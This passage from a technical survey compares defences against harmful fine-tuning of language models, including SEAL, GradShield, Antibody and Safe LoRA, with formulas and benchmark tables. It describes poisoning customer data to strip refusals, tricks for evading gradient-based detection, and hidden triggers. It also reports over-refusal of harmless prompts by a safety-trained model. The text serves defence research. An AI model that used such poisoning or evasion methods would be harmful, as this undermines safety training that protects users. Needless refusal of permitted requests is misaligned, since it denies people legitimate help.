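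### Results on REDORCA

Shen and colleagues built a test dataset called REDORCA. It contains 90,000 ordinary instructions with answers from the public dataset SlimOrca, and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The safety dataset was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca.

They measured a win rate. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with that of a model fine-tuned on all of REDORCA, so 50% means no improvement over plain SFT. Two sets of prompts test mainly safety: Anthropic HH, which contains conversations meant to train helpful and harmless assistants, and HEx-PHI, the harmful instructions from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. Held-out SlimOrca prompts test the customer's task. Each selection method kept 80% of the examples. DSIR, one of the baselines, keeps examples whose word sequences resemble those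 in the safety dataset. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: HH / HEx-PHI / SlimOrca | Merlinite-7B: HH / HEx-PHI / SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 / 56.3 / 50.8 | 60.0 / 50.0 / 55.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 / 54.0 / 55.8 | 62.3 / 56.4 / 53.0 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 / 64.5 / 54.2 | 64.4 / 62.9 / 53.6 |
| SEAL | 60.2 / 69.3 / 53.9 | 76.7 / 61.5 / 55.8 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 67.2 / 77.3 / 53.9 | 76.4 / 64.9 / 53.8 |

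SEAL improved safety on both Llama and Merlinite without hurting task performance. SafeInstr, which adds a few refusals to the training data, did nearly as well as SEAL on HEx-PHI with Llama and slightly better with Merlinite. Combining the two gave the best HEx-PHI result on both models, which makes sense because SEAL removes harmful examples but doesn't add safe ones.

A win rate is a weaker measure than a harmful score because it does not measure how many harmful requests the model answers. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the plain SFT model declines to help with hacking but mentions online tutorials, and the other model wins with a shorter, cleaner refusal. A win rate of 69% could therefore mean that the winning model refuses many requests that the plain SFT model answers, or that both models refuse and the winner's refusals are often better worded.

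Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. SEAL's win rate on HEx-PHI was 68.8% for Llama-3-8B, almost the same as in the original, but only 50.3% for Llama-2-7B. They had SEAL discard 10% of REDORCA (about 11,000 examples) instead of 20%, so at least half of the unsafe examples stayed in the training data even if the ranking was perfect.

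### How much comes from training on less data

The control that matters most is random selection, because a smaller dataset means fewer training steps and therefore less damage to the aligned model. Shen and colleagues ran this control for Merlinite at two sizes, with selectors trained on two smaller models, Pythia-2.8B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. Gains are in percentage points over plain SFT, and the safety gain averages HH and HEx-PHI:

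| Examples kept | Safety gain | Task gain | Selector training (hours) | Fine-tuning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 15.2 | 2.9 | None | 3 |
| SEAL 20%, Pythia selector | 14.5 | 4.7 | 14 | 3 |
| SEAL 20%, Phi-3 selector | 14.2 | 3.3 | 20 | 3 |
| Random 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 | None | 13 |
| SEAL 80%, Pythia selector | 15.7 | 4.8 | 14 | 13 |
| SEAL 80%, Phi-3 selector | 19.1 | 5.8 | 20 | 13 |

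When 20% of the examples were kept, random selection made the model as safe as SEAL did, even though about a fifth of the randomly chosen examples were still unsafe. SEAL's selection added at most 1.8 points on the task. At 80%, SEAL gained 10.7 to 14.1 points more in safety than random selection. Shen and colleagues conclude that SEAL preserves safety for any share between 20% and 80%, but at 20% the smaller amount of training is enough to explain the result.

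The 80% setting also suits REDORCA unusually well because it discards 22,400 of the 112,000 examples, and the dataset contains about 22,000 unsafe ones. A provider would not know how many unsafe examples a customer's upload contains. Hu and colleagues also object that a percentage cut-off is impractical when the share of harmful data is unknown.

The table also shows that selectors transfer between models. The Merlinite column in the earlier table likewise used a selector from Phi-3. A small selector model reduces the compute needed, but training still took 14 to 20 hours on A6000 graphics cards, compared with 16 hours for plain SFT on the whole dataset. With the Pythia selector and 20% of the data, the total was 17 hours. A company that fine-tunes many models on one dataset trains the selector only once, but a fine-tuning service that receives a new dataset from each customer would have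 to train one every time.

### What the selector may be recognising

In REDORCA, the ordinary examples and the safety dataset both come from SlimOrca, while the unsafe examples come from a separate collection of conversations with a different style. A model trained on SlimOrca should predict other SlimOrca answers well, whatever their content. The selector could therefore separate ordinary examples from unsafe ones by source, without any signal about harm. The successful transfer from much smaller models fits this explanation, since even a weak model can learn a dataset's style. The experiment does not test harmful answers written in the style of the ordinary data, which a real attacker could produce.

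SEAL can also give harmless examples a low rank. Of the three lowest-ranked examples that Shen and colleagues print for Llama-3-8B, only one is harmful, a reply that encourages a user to train a dog to attack people. The other two are ordinary instruction tasks. Shen and colleagues describe the lowest-ranked data as either harmful or low in quality. This could be a problem for a customer with unusual but legitimate data, which SEAL could rank as low in quality.

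When all the customer's data was harmless, SEAL made little difference. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 90% of the examples kept, its win rates were 52.0% on HH and 52.6% on HEx-PHI, while its task win rate fell to 49.84%. Random selection did slightly better on HEx-PHI, at 53.5%, and worse on the task, at 48.75%. In this test, the safety dataset came from Alpaca and the customer's data from OpenOrca, so the selector could not rely on the two having a shared source.

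A provider that already has a safety dataset could train on it alone. Shen and colleagues tested this on the small Pythia-1B model, measuring win rates against a model trained on the safety dataset plus all of the customer's data. When half of the customer's data was unsafe, training on the safety dataset alone had a win rate of 61.3% on the safety benchmark HEx-PHI and 52.5% on the customer's task. Adding the examples SEAL had selected raised the task win rate to 55.9% but lowered the HEx-PHI win rate to 58.5%.

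Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found a further weakness in the ranking. With SEAL on Llama-3.1-8B, 5% of the REDORCA examples held 42% of the total weight. The slope of a softmax weight is roughly proportional to the weight itself, so an example that has fallen near zero hardly moves again, and its place in the ranking depends heavily on early, noisy updates. Yet the 80% cut-off falls among these low-weight examples. Shi and colleagues add a term to the selector's objective that penalises uneven weights,

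$$\lambda\sum_i \sigma_i\log\sigma_i,$$

written here for weights that add up to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the share held by the top 5% fell to 13%.

They tested the change on answers to patients' questions. The pool had 20,000 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten to be safer and 5,000 original answers with high risk scores, and each method kept 20,000. The figures are the percentages of answers to patient-safety prompts that a judge model rated safe:

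| Data used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 | 57.3 | 79.8 |
| Random 80% | 62.9 | 81.8 |
| SEAL | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| SEAL with the evenness term | 69.3 | 85.6 |

SEAL beat random selection by only 1.8 and 0.9 points, and the evenness term added 4.6 and 3.0 points. Two features of the test make selection easier, as they did with REDORCA. The cut-off matches the true share of risky answers, and the same model rewrote both the safety dataset and the safe part of the pool, so a selector could again succeed by detecting that model's style.

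### The Bayesian data scheduler

Hu and colleagues keep every example and use the learned weights during fine-tuning, so they don't need to choose a cut-off or train a second time. Their Bayesian data scheduler samples both the model's parameters and the example weights from a probability distribution, given the customer's data and the safety dataset. It samples by taking gradient steps with random noise added. It updates the model using the sum of the safety loss and the weighted task loss. It updates the weights using SEAL's shortcut plus noise, so it also assumes that the auxiliary loss is near zero.

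The Bayesian framing seems to contribute little to the results. It lets a provider express prior beliefs about the weights, but every informative prior that Hu and colleagues tried raised the harmful score to at least 20%, from 1.2% with their default, which puts no prior constraint on the weights. The softmax matters more because it fixes the total of the weights. Without a fixed total, the update can only lower each weight, since the loss is always positive, and harmless examples lose influence along with harmful ones. The harmful score was 16.7% when a separate sigmoid for each example replaced the softmax.

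In the main tests, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for SST-2 on 1,000 customer examples, with 1,000 safety examples from BeaverTails. The harmful score stayed between 1.1% and 1.6% for poison ratios up to 20%, while plain SFT reached 61.7% and Lisa 39.1%. At a poison ratio of 90%, the score was 1.5% and task accuracy was 92.9%. When all the customer examples were harmful, the score was 1.8%, but with 5,000 safety examples. The score also stayed below 2% when the harmful examples came from other collections, which partly addresses the concern about shared sources.

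Two further experiments show where the protection comes from. At a poison ratio of 30%, the results were:

| Version | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights but no safety dataset | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Safety dataset but no weights | 11.2 | 93.7 |
| Both | 1.2 | 93.3 |

Without the safety dataset, the model learns the harmful answers as readily as the rest, so the weights can no longer tell them apart by their loss. Training on both datasets together prevents most of the harmful behavior, and the weights remove most of what remains. The basic form of SEAL leaves the safety dataset out of the final fine-tuning, which may be one reason its gains look more modest, although Hu and colleagues did not include SEAL among their baselines.

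This much safety training could also make a model refuse too often. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the model fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts, including a question about poisoning a character in a video game. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the base model's limited understanding, but they don't report the refusal rate for plain SFT, so it is unclear whether the scheduler made the problem worse.

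The SEAL paper reports 2.04 minutes per pass over the data, against 2.01 for plain fine-tuning. The difference is surprisingly small for a method that also trains on a safety batch at every step. For new uploads, a separate network with 125 million parameters can read an example and output its weight. After training on SST-2, this network assigned weights to AG News data without further training, and the harmful score there was 2.8%.

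Other methods apply learned selection to the safety examples. *Two to Tango* (2026) selects customer examples and safe reference answers together, then corrects the gradient towards those references. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) solves a two-level optimization problem to pick a single safety example, then trains an already damaged model on it for ten passes to repair its refusals.

### Keeping part of a rejected example

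When SEAL drops a bad answer, it also drops the question. Xiao and colleagues, whose team includes a SEAL author, think this reduces variety, so they have the model write new answers to some of the questions during training. Their best version does this for the 10% of questions that currently rank lowest. On REDORCA, this lowered the loss on the safety dataset from 0.85 with ordinary selection to 0.82, and the loss on the customer's data from 1.25 to 1.02. The second drop may partly reflect how easily a model predicts its own answers. For this task they report losses and general question-answering scores but not how often the model complies with harmful requests, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

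Li and colleagues remove individual tokens instead. Their method, TOSS, trains one reference model on harmful answers and another on good task data, and scores each token of the customer's answers by

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{harmful}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token with a probability of 0.4 under the harmful model and 0.02 under the task model scores 3.0. TOSS excludes the highest-scoring 10% of tokens across the whole dataset from the loss. On Llama-3-8B it had win rates of 87.5% on HEx-PHI and 68.4% on SlimOrca, compared with 68.8% and 57.4% for SEAL. Averaging the scores over each example and dropping whole examples gave much worse results, which supports filtering by token.

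The comparison still favours TOSS. Dropping 10% of tokens can remove the most harmful words from all 22,000 unsafe examples, while dropping 10% of examples leaves at least half of them intact. TOSS's reference models were also trained on data closely related to both halves of REDORCA, so TOSS had examples of the kind of harm it had to find. In the same experiment, dropping 10% of tokens at random brought the HEx-PHI win rate to 65.0%, less than four points below SEAL's.

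## GradShield and Antibody, which score or weight each example's gradient

GradShield and Antibody judge each training example using the model's own gradients or probabilities, whereas SEAL has to train a selector for every new dataset. GradShield estimates how far training on each example would push the model away from refusing, and deletes the examples with the highest estimates. Antibody keeps every example but shrinks the gradients of those that look harmful. It also changes the safety training before fine-tuning so that harmful examples produce small gradients from the start.

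### GradShield's harmfulness score

Hu and colleagues, who presented GradShield at the ICLR 2026 conference and are not the group behind the Bayesian data scheduler, define an example's harmfulness by leaving it out. Imagine fine-tuning the model twice, once on the whole dataset and once without example $x$. The harmfulness of $x$ is

$$h^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(\theta_{\text{without }x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S(\theta_{\text{with }x})\big],$$

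where $S$ is a safety score (higher is safer) and the averages run over the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples. Measuring this directly would take at least one extra training run per example. GradShield replaces it with a dot product:

$$h(x) = u(x)\cdot\nabla S(\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the aligned model's weights and $u(x)$ is the update that the optimiser derives from the example's loss gradient. A training step on $x$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,u(x)$. In plain gradient descent, $u(x)$ is the loss gradient itself.

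Suppose the safety score has the gradient (1, −2) and an example's loss has the gradient (2, −1). The example's score is their dot product, 2 + 2 = 4, so a small training step on it lowers the safety score by about 4 times the learning rate, or 0.4 at a learning rate of 0.1. An example with the loss gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −3, so training on it would raise the safety score. A positive dot product here means the same as a gradient conflict in SafeGrad, because a safety score rises when a safety loss falls.

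The usual measures of safety, such as attack success rate, have no gradient, so Hu and colleagues use the first token of the model's answer to a harmful prompt. Their safety score is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". A logit is the number the model computes for a token before converting the logits of all tokens into probabilities. The difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If "I" has a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.009, the score is ln 100, or about 4.6.

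Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first token on every harmful prompt for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on about 85% of them for Qwen2.5-7B. During harmful fine-tuning, "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 25 steps. An attacker might try to avoid this signal by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this." GradShield still kept the attack success rate to 7% in a test of this trick, compared with 100% without a defence.

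One harmful prompt is enough to compute the scores. Hu and colleagues scored 500 examples with ten different prompts and found a correlation of 0.92 between the scores from a single prompt and the average over the other nine. The 500 examples came from two harmless and three harmful datasets, and the large differences between those datasets probably raise the correlation. Scores from different prompts may agree less within a single customer's dataset.

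### What the theorem covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out quantity satisfies

$$h^*(x) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(x)\cdot\nabla S(\theta)\big] + O(n\eta^2),$$

where $n$ is the number of training steps and the average runs over the weights that the model passes through during fine-tuning. They assume that the safety score is differentiable, that the size of each update has an upper limit, and that the learning rate is small and constant.

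The proof inserts $x$ at a random point in a training run and tracks how the safety score changes. The step on $x$ changes the score by $-\eta$ times the dot product. Every later step then starts from slightly different weights, which changes its effect on safety by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$. Up to $n$ of these later changes add up to the error term. The proof also requires gradients that vary smoothly with the weights, which the stated assumptions do not guarantee.

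The error relative to the main term is proportional to $n\eta$. The main experiments take about 410 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so $n\eta$ is about 0.04. The error also depends on how sharply the losses curve and how large the updates are, which the theorem doesn't quantify, so a small $n\eta$ doesn't guarantee a small error. The practical score departs further from the theorem because it uses only the initial weights and one safety prompt.

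Using the initial weights may be an advantage. If a dataset contains 100 harmful examples, training on 99 of them makes the model about as unsafe as training on all 100, so each example's leave-one-out harmfulness would be near zero. At the aligned model's initial weights, no harmful example has had any effect yet, so each one can still receive a high score.

GradShield's score is one of several ways to estimate a training example's influence on a model's behaviour. Classical influence functions estimate it at the end of training and require inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives, which is impractical for a language model. GradShield needs only first derivatives.

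### From scores to a filtered dataset

GradShield filters the data only if ordinary fine-tuning has produced an unsafe model:

1. The provider fine-tunes the aligned model on all the customer's data and tests its safety. If it passes, the customer receives it.
2. If it fails, the provider scores every example and sets a threshold.
3. The provider fine-tunes the aligned model again, using only the examples below the threshold, and tests both safety and task performance.
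4. If safety is too low, the provider lowers the threshold. If task performance is too low, it raises the threshold. It then repeats step 3.
5. If no model passes both tests within a set number of attempts, the provider rejects the job.

GradShield sets its threshold from the scores because the provider does not know how many examples are harmful. It fits one normal distribution to the scores, then a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, GradShield puts the threshold at the top of the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, it puts the threshold two standard deviations above the mean, which removes about 2.3% of the examples if the scores are normally distributed, even when none are harmful.

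The mixture is essential when the poison ratio is high. Suppose all harmless examples score 0, all harmful ones score 1, and a share $p$ is harmful. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The single-curve threshold is the mean plus two standard deviations. For $p = 0.1$, it is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, which separates the two groups. For $p = 0.3$, it is 1.22, which is higher than any example's score, so the filter would remove nothing. The same failure occurs at any poison ratio above 20%.

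Scoring takes about as long as one pass over the data, adding 25% to a four-pass job. The second fine-tuning run adds another four passes, so a poisoned upload takes nine passes instead of four. If the model passes the first test, the only added time is the test itself.

### Results for GradShield

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 Samsum dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful examples. They used three kinds of harmful data: LAT-Harmful, which pairs harmful questions with direct answers; Anthropic's red-teaming conversations; and the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" examples, which contain no toxic text. Their attack success rate is the share of answers to 100 harmful prompts that contain none of a list of refusal phrases. BackdoorAlign, one of the baselines, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests when the prompt carries a secret prefix. Attack success rates, in per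 cent, were:

| Method | LAT-Harmful | Red-teaming | Obedient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| No defence | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard filter | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| SafeInstr | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| BackdoorAlign | 84 | 2 | 11 |
| Safe LoRA | 99 | 18 | 62 |
| SEAL | 98 | 15 | Not tested |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Llama Guard, which reads the text of each example, did almost as well as GradShield on openly harmful answers. It fell further behind on the identity data, which contains little harmful text. SafeInstr showed the opposite pattern and failed only against the strongest poison.

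The summary task scores were between 51% and 54% with every defence, compared with 34% before fine-tuning. On four other tasks with the LAT-Harmful poison, the results were:

| Task | Task score before / no defence / GradShield (%) | Attack success, no defence / GradShield (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 75 / 92 / 91 | 99 / 5 |
| GSM8K | 86 / 83 / 87 | 97 / 0 |
| ARC-easy | 87 / 97 / 94 | 96 / 4 |
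| ARC-challenge | 74 / 81 / 79 | 99 / 5 |

ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Each score comes from 100 test cases, so a difference of two or three points amounts to two or three questions. GradShield also kept attack success at 0% or 1% on Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and a smaller Llama model.

Hu and colleagues summarise these results as an attack success rate consistently under 6%, but heavier poisoning exceeds that figure. With 1,000 examples in total, they measured:

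| Poison ratio | No defence | GradShield, one search | GradShield, two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 1 | Not needed |
| 30% | 98 | 2 | Not needed |
| 50% | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 70% | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 97 | 95 | 25 |

A provider running the full procedure would test each of these models and presumably refuse to release those with high rates.

Hu and colleagues do not report how many harmless examples GradShield removed, and the stable task scores are weak evidence that it removed few. The undefended model scored 52% with 900 dialogue summaries in its training data and 51% with only 100 (a poison ratio of 90%). GradShield could therefore have deleted most of the harmless summaries without much effect on the score. A customer with a harder task, or with rare cases that matter, might notice the loss.

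The score also depends on a well-aligned starting model. When Hu and colleagues computed it with models that had already been trained on harmful data, it no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones, and the models trained on the filtered data became harmful. They also assume the safety test is accurate, which excludes attacks designed to pass it, such as hidden triggers.

### Comparison with known harmful examples

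DABUF compares each training example with known harmful examples rather than with a safety score. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) measure the cosine similarity between each training example's loss gradient and the combined gradient of the known harmful examples, then remove the $K$ most similar training examples. To save computation, they compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. Cosine similarity depends only on a gradient's direction, but GradShield's dot product also grows with the length of the update, so an example that causes large updates can get a high GradShield score even if it is only slightly aligned with harm.

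Pan and colleagues found that long answers weaken the gradient signal. A harmful answer may contain a few dangerous passages among many ordinary words, which dominate the total gradient and make it resemble the gradients of much of the harmless data. For this reason, model outputs made especially poor reference examples. For jailbreak data, they used Llama Guard to flag fewer than 200 of over 40,000 training examples as suspicious, had people check them, and used the confirmed ones as the reference. This improved detection by up to 7.5% over the best existing method, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

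GradShield avoids part of the problem because its safety score covers only the first token of an answer, but the training example's gradient still covers the whole answer. DABUF also needs a value for $K$, which is as hard to choose as SEAL's percentage when the number of harmful examples is unknown.

### Antibody's alignment stage

Antibody builds on Booster, a defence from the group that designed Lisa. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalise the progress that it makes:

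$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{g_{\text{harm}}}{\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert}\right)\right].$$

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is the SFT loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals, $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the gradient of $L_{\text{harm}}$, and $\rho$ is the length of the simulated step.

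*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bracketed term and calls it the sharpness loss, $L_{\text{sharp}}$. It is approximately the length of the simulated step, $\rho$, times the length of the harmful gradient. If that gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a simulated step of length 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5. Reducing the term therefore shortens harmful gradients. $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps refusals likely, so the model should end up on a plateau where harmful answers are improbable and a small training step does little to change that.

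Keeping the gradients of harmful examples small is difficult because the gradient at the model's output is normally largest when the training answer is improbable, as Qi and colleagues found for the first tokens of harmful answers. One way to shrink these gradients is to make harmful answers more probable. Huang and colleagues found that their Booster model started fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than an ordinary aligned model, although that loss then fell much more slowly. For Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues measured the gradients directly and found that, at the start of fine-tuning, harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones, and smaller gradients than they had after standard safety training.

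Antibody's full alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{ref}}\,L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}}),$$

with the weight on sharpness recalculated at each step:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; \xi - \frac{\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\rVert^2}\right).$$

This comes from the same kind of closest-direction problem as Entesari and Fazlyab's filter. It finds the update that is closest to the alignment gradient while still reducing sharpness by a required amount. Nguyen and colleagues set $\xi$ to 5, so $\lambda_t$ is 5 when the two gradients are at right angles, the same as Booster's fixed default. $\lambda_t$ rises when the gradients conflict and falls when they agree.

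The last term, weighted by $\lambda_{\text{ref}} = 0.05$, trains the model to give a generic refusal even after a simulated harmful step has moved its weights to $\theta_{\text{pert}}$. This prepares the model for the fine-tuning stage, which uses the probability of refusal to identify harmful examples.

### Weights during fine-tuning

For each example in a batch, Antibody compares the customer's answer $y_i$ with a generic refusal $y_r$, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and turns the comparison into a weight:

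$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$, which is 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The training step uses the weighted sum of the examples' gradients instead of their average. Suppose two harmless examples each score 2 and a harmful one scores −3. Antibody gives the harmless examples weights of 49.8% each and the harmful one 0.3%, whereas averaging would give each 33%.

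The formula tends to give shorter answers more weight, a weakness hidden by the derivation's assumption that answers are of similar length. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a ten-token answer has a log-probability of −2.2 and a 100-token answer −22.3. With equally likely refusals, the short answer would receive about 500 million times the weight of the long one. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens would avoid this.

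### Results for Antibody

Nguyen and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B themselves and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples with a poison ratio of 20%, or 700 examples for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. They noticed that earlier work, including Booster, used overlapping harmful datasets for safety training, attack and testing, and they built separate ones. Each cell gives the harmful score followed by task accuracy, both as percentages. For AlpacaEval, accuracy is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

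| Task | Plain SFT | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.3 / 92.7 | 22.9 / 92.5 | 14.3 / 92.6 | 1.5 / 93.6 |
| AG News | 34.6 / 85.4 | 20.9 / 84.5 | 15.9 / 86.7 | 1.2 / 87.3 |
| GSM8K | 23.9 / 10.9 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 39.5 / 61.4 | 11.4 / 57.6 | 36.9 / 65.2 | 24.2 / 58.1 |

Antibody was much safer than the others on the first three tasks. On AlpacaEval, Lisa was safer than Antibody, and plain SFT learned more. The AlpacaEval run lasted 100 passes instead of 20, which gives harmful gradients more time to accumulate. Open-ended answers also vary in length far more than sentiment labels, so the length effect may have contributed.

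On GSM8K, Antibody's harmful score stayed between 0.9% and 1.3% for poison ratios from 0 to 25%, while Booster's rose from 1.4% to 13.5%. Antibody's score began to rise only when the learning rate reached 0.0001, ten times the default. Hu and colleagues used that rate in GradShield's main tests, so the two methods' results come from different training conditions.

The components build on each other. On GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues added them one at a time:

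| Version | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| With the sharpness loss in alignment | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| With weights in fine-tuning as well | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| With the refusal loss as well | 1.2 | 15.1 |

Recalculating $\lambda_t$ matters less. With a constant value, Antibody's harmful score on GSM8K was 2.2%. The experiments do not include the fine-tuning weights on an ordinary aligned model, so they do not show how well the weights work without the special alignment stage.

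Much of Antibody's advantage over Booster may come from defending both the alignment and fine-tuning stages. When Nguyen and colleagues aligned Llama-2 with Booster and fine-tuned it with Lisa, the average harmful score over SST-2, AG News and GSM8K was 1.8%, compared with 1.3% for Antibody. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination scored 2.7% and Antibody 4.7%, because Antibody's score on SST-2 was 11.3%. Antibody had higher task accuracy on Llama-2, 65.2% compared with 62.6%.

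Antibody's alignment took 5.8 hours, compared with one hour for standard safety training, but a provider does this only once. Fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, and every job requires that extra time.

### Discarding an example or shrinking its gradient

If GradShield wrongly flags a harmless example, the model never learns from it. Antibody recalculates its weights at every step, so a harmless example can regain influence as the model learns from similar ones. An unusual example has few similar ones, so its weight may stay near zero throughout training. The customer would find this harder to notice than a deletion, because the example remains in the dataset.

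A harmful example that gets past GradShield's threshold trains the model at full strength in every pass, but the safety test may reveal the problem, and the provider can then search again. Antibody never removes a harmful example completely, and it has no such test, although a provider could add one. In a run with 200 harmful examples and 20 passes, harmful examples appear 4,000 times. If each appearance has 1% of its ordinary weight, their combined effect is roughly that of 40 full-strength appearances.

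Antibody's mistakes can reinforce themselves, because if harmful examples make refusals less likely, their scores rise and they gain weight. The refusal loss in the alignment stage is meant to prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on harmful examples from a different source, the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, and found that the harmful and harmless scores moved further apart during fine-tuning. For this test, they showed only the distribution of scores, not how often the final model answered harmful requests.

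Antibody's softmax becomes a problem at very high poison ratios because the weights in a batch always add up to 1. If every example in a batch is harmful, the batch still trains the model at full strength. With batches of 16, this almost never happens at a poison ratio of 20%, but at 90% it would happen in about 19% of batches. GradShield doesn't have this limitation because it can delete as many examples as the safety test requires.

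Both methods score or weight an answer as a whole, so neither can keep the safe part of an answer that turns harmful. The loss in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* is designed to do this.

### Control of the alignment stage

GradShield can start from any well-aligned model whose gradients the provider can compute. A company that offers fine-tuning for another developer's open model could use it without repeating the safety training. To use Antibody, a provider must control the safety training and have a few thousand harmful prompts, each with both a refusal and a harmful answer. When Antibody used 1,000 prompts instead of 4,972, its average harmful score over three tasks rose from 1.3% to 6.4%, compared with 39.3% for Booster with 1,000 prompts.

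Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, point out that privacy rules or contracts may prevent a provider from inspecting all of a customer's data, and that defences applied at the alignment stage, such as Booster, never need to see it. This advantage applies only to Antibody's alignment stage, because the weights it uses during fine-tuning depend on every example. Akram and colleagues also combined Booster with Vaccine, which trains the model to stay safe when its internal signals shift, but they tested each version once on ten prompts, too few to tell whether the combination helps.

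GradShield could miss harmful examples when used on a model aligned with Antibody. Antibody's alignment stage shrinks the gradients of harmful examples, and GradShield's score tends to shrink with them. Harmful examples could then score in the same range as harmless ones, where a threshold based on the distribution of scores would not catch them.

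## Safe LoRA, which projects the finished weight update

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need the customer's data, unlike GradShield and Antibody. It edits the weights after LoRA training has ended, comparing each layer's weight update with the change that alignment made to the same layer and replacing the updates that match it least. The provider needs only the model's weights from before and after alignment, with no safety dataset or further training. AsFT and CWAC, by contrast, restrict weight changes during training.

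### The alignment matrix and two projections

For each layer with a LoRA update, the alignment matrix is

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

Many developers of open models publish both a base model and a chat model, so the provider can subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. Hsu and colleagues also tried a chat model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples as the unaligned model. The results were almost the same, so they use the base model by default. The difference between the base and chat weights covers everything the developer changed, including conversational style and instruction following as well as refusals.

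Let $\Delta W = sBA$ be the LoRA update. The exact projection matrix is

$$\hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top},$$

and the projected update is $\hat C\,\Delta W$. The columns of $V$ are directions in which alignment changed the layer's output. The projection keeps the part of the update that combinations of these columns can produce and removes the rest. Hsu and colleagues assume that the remaining part is compatible with safety.

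Computing the inverse took 2.17 seconds on an H100 graphics card, so they also propose a version that took 0.0086 seconds:

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. The main experiments use this faster version.

### Which layers to change

Projecting every layer could remove what the customer wanted the model to learn, so Safe LoRA projects only some layers. For each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers, and replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$ if the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$. The provider can instead choose a number $K$ and project the $K$ updates with the lowest similarity. Projecting an update only requires multiplying $B$ by $C$, so the result is still a LoRA update of the same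 size.

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA updates for 64 attention matrices in Llama-2-7B-Chat, two in each of its 32 layers. When the training data were dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.35 projected the updates to seven of these matrices, about 11%.

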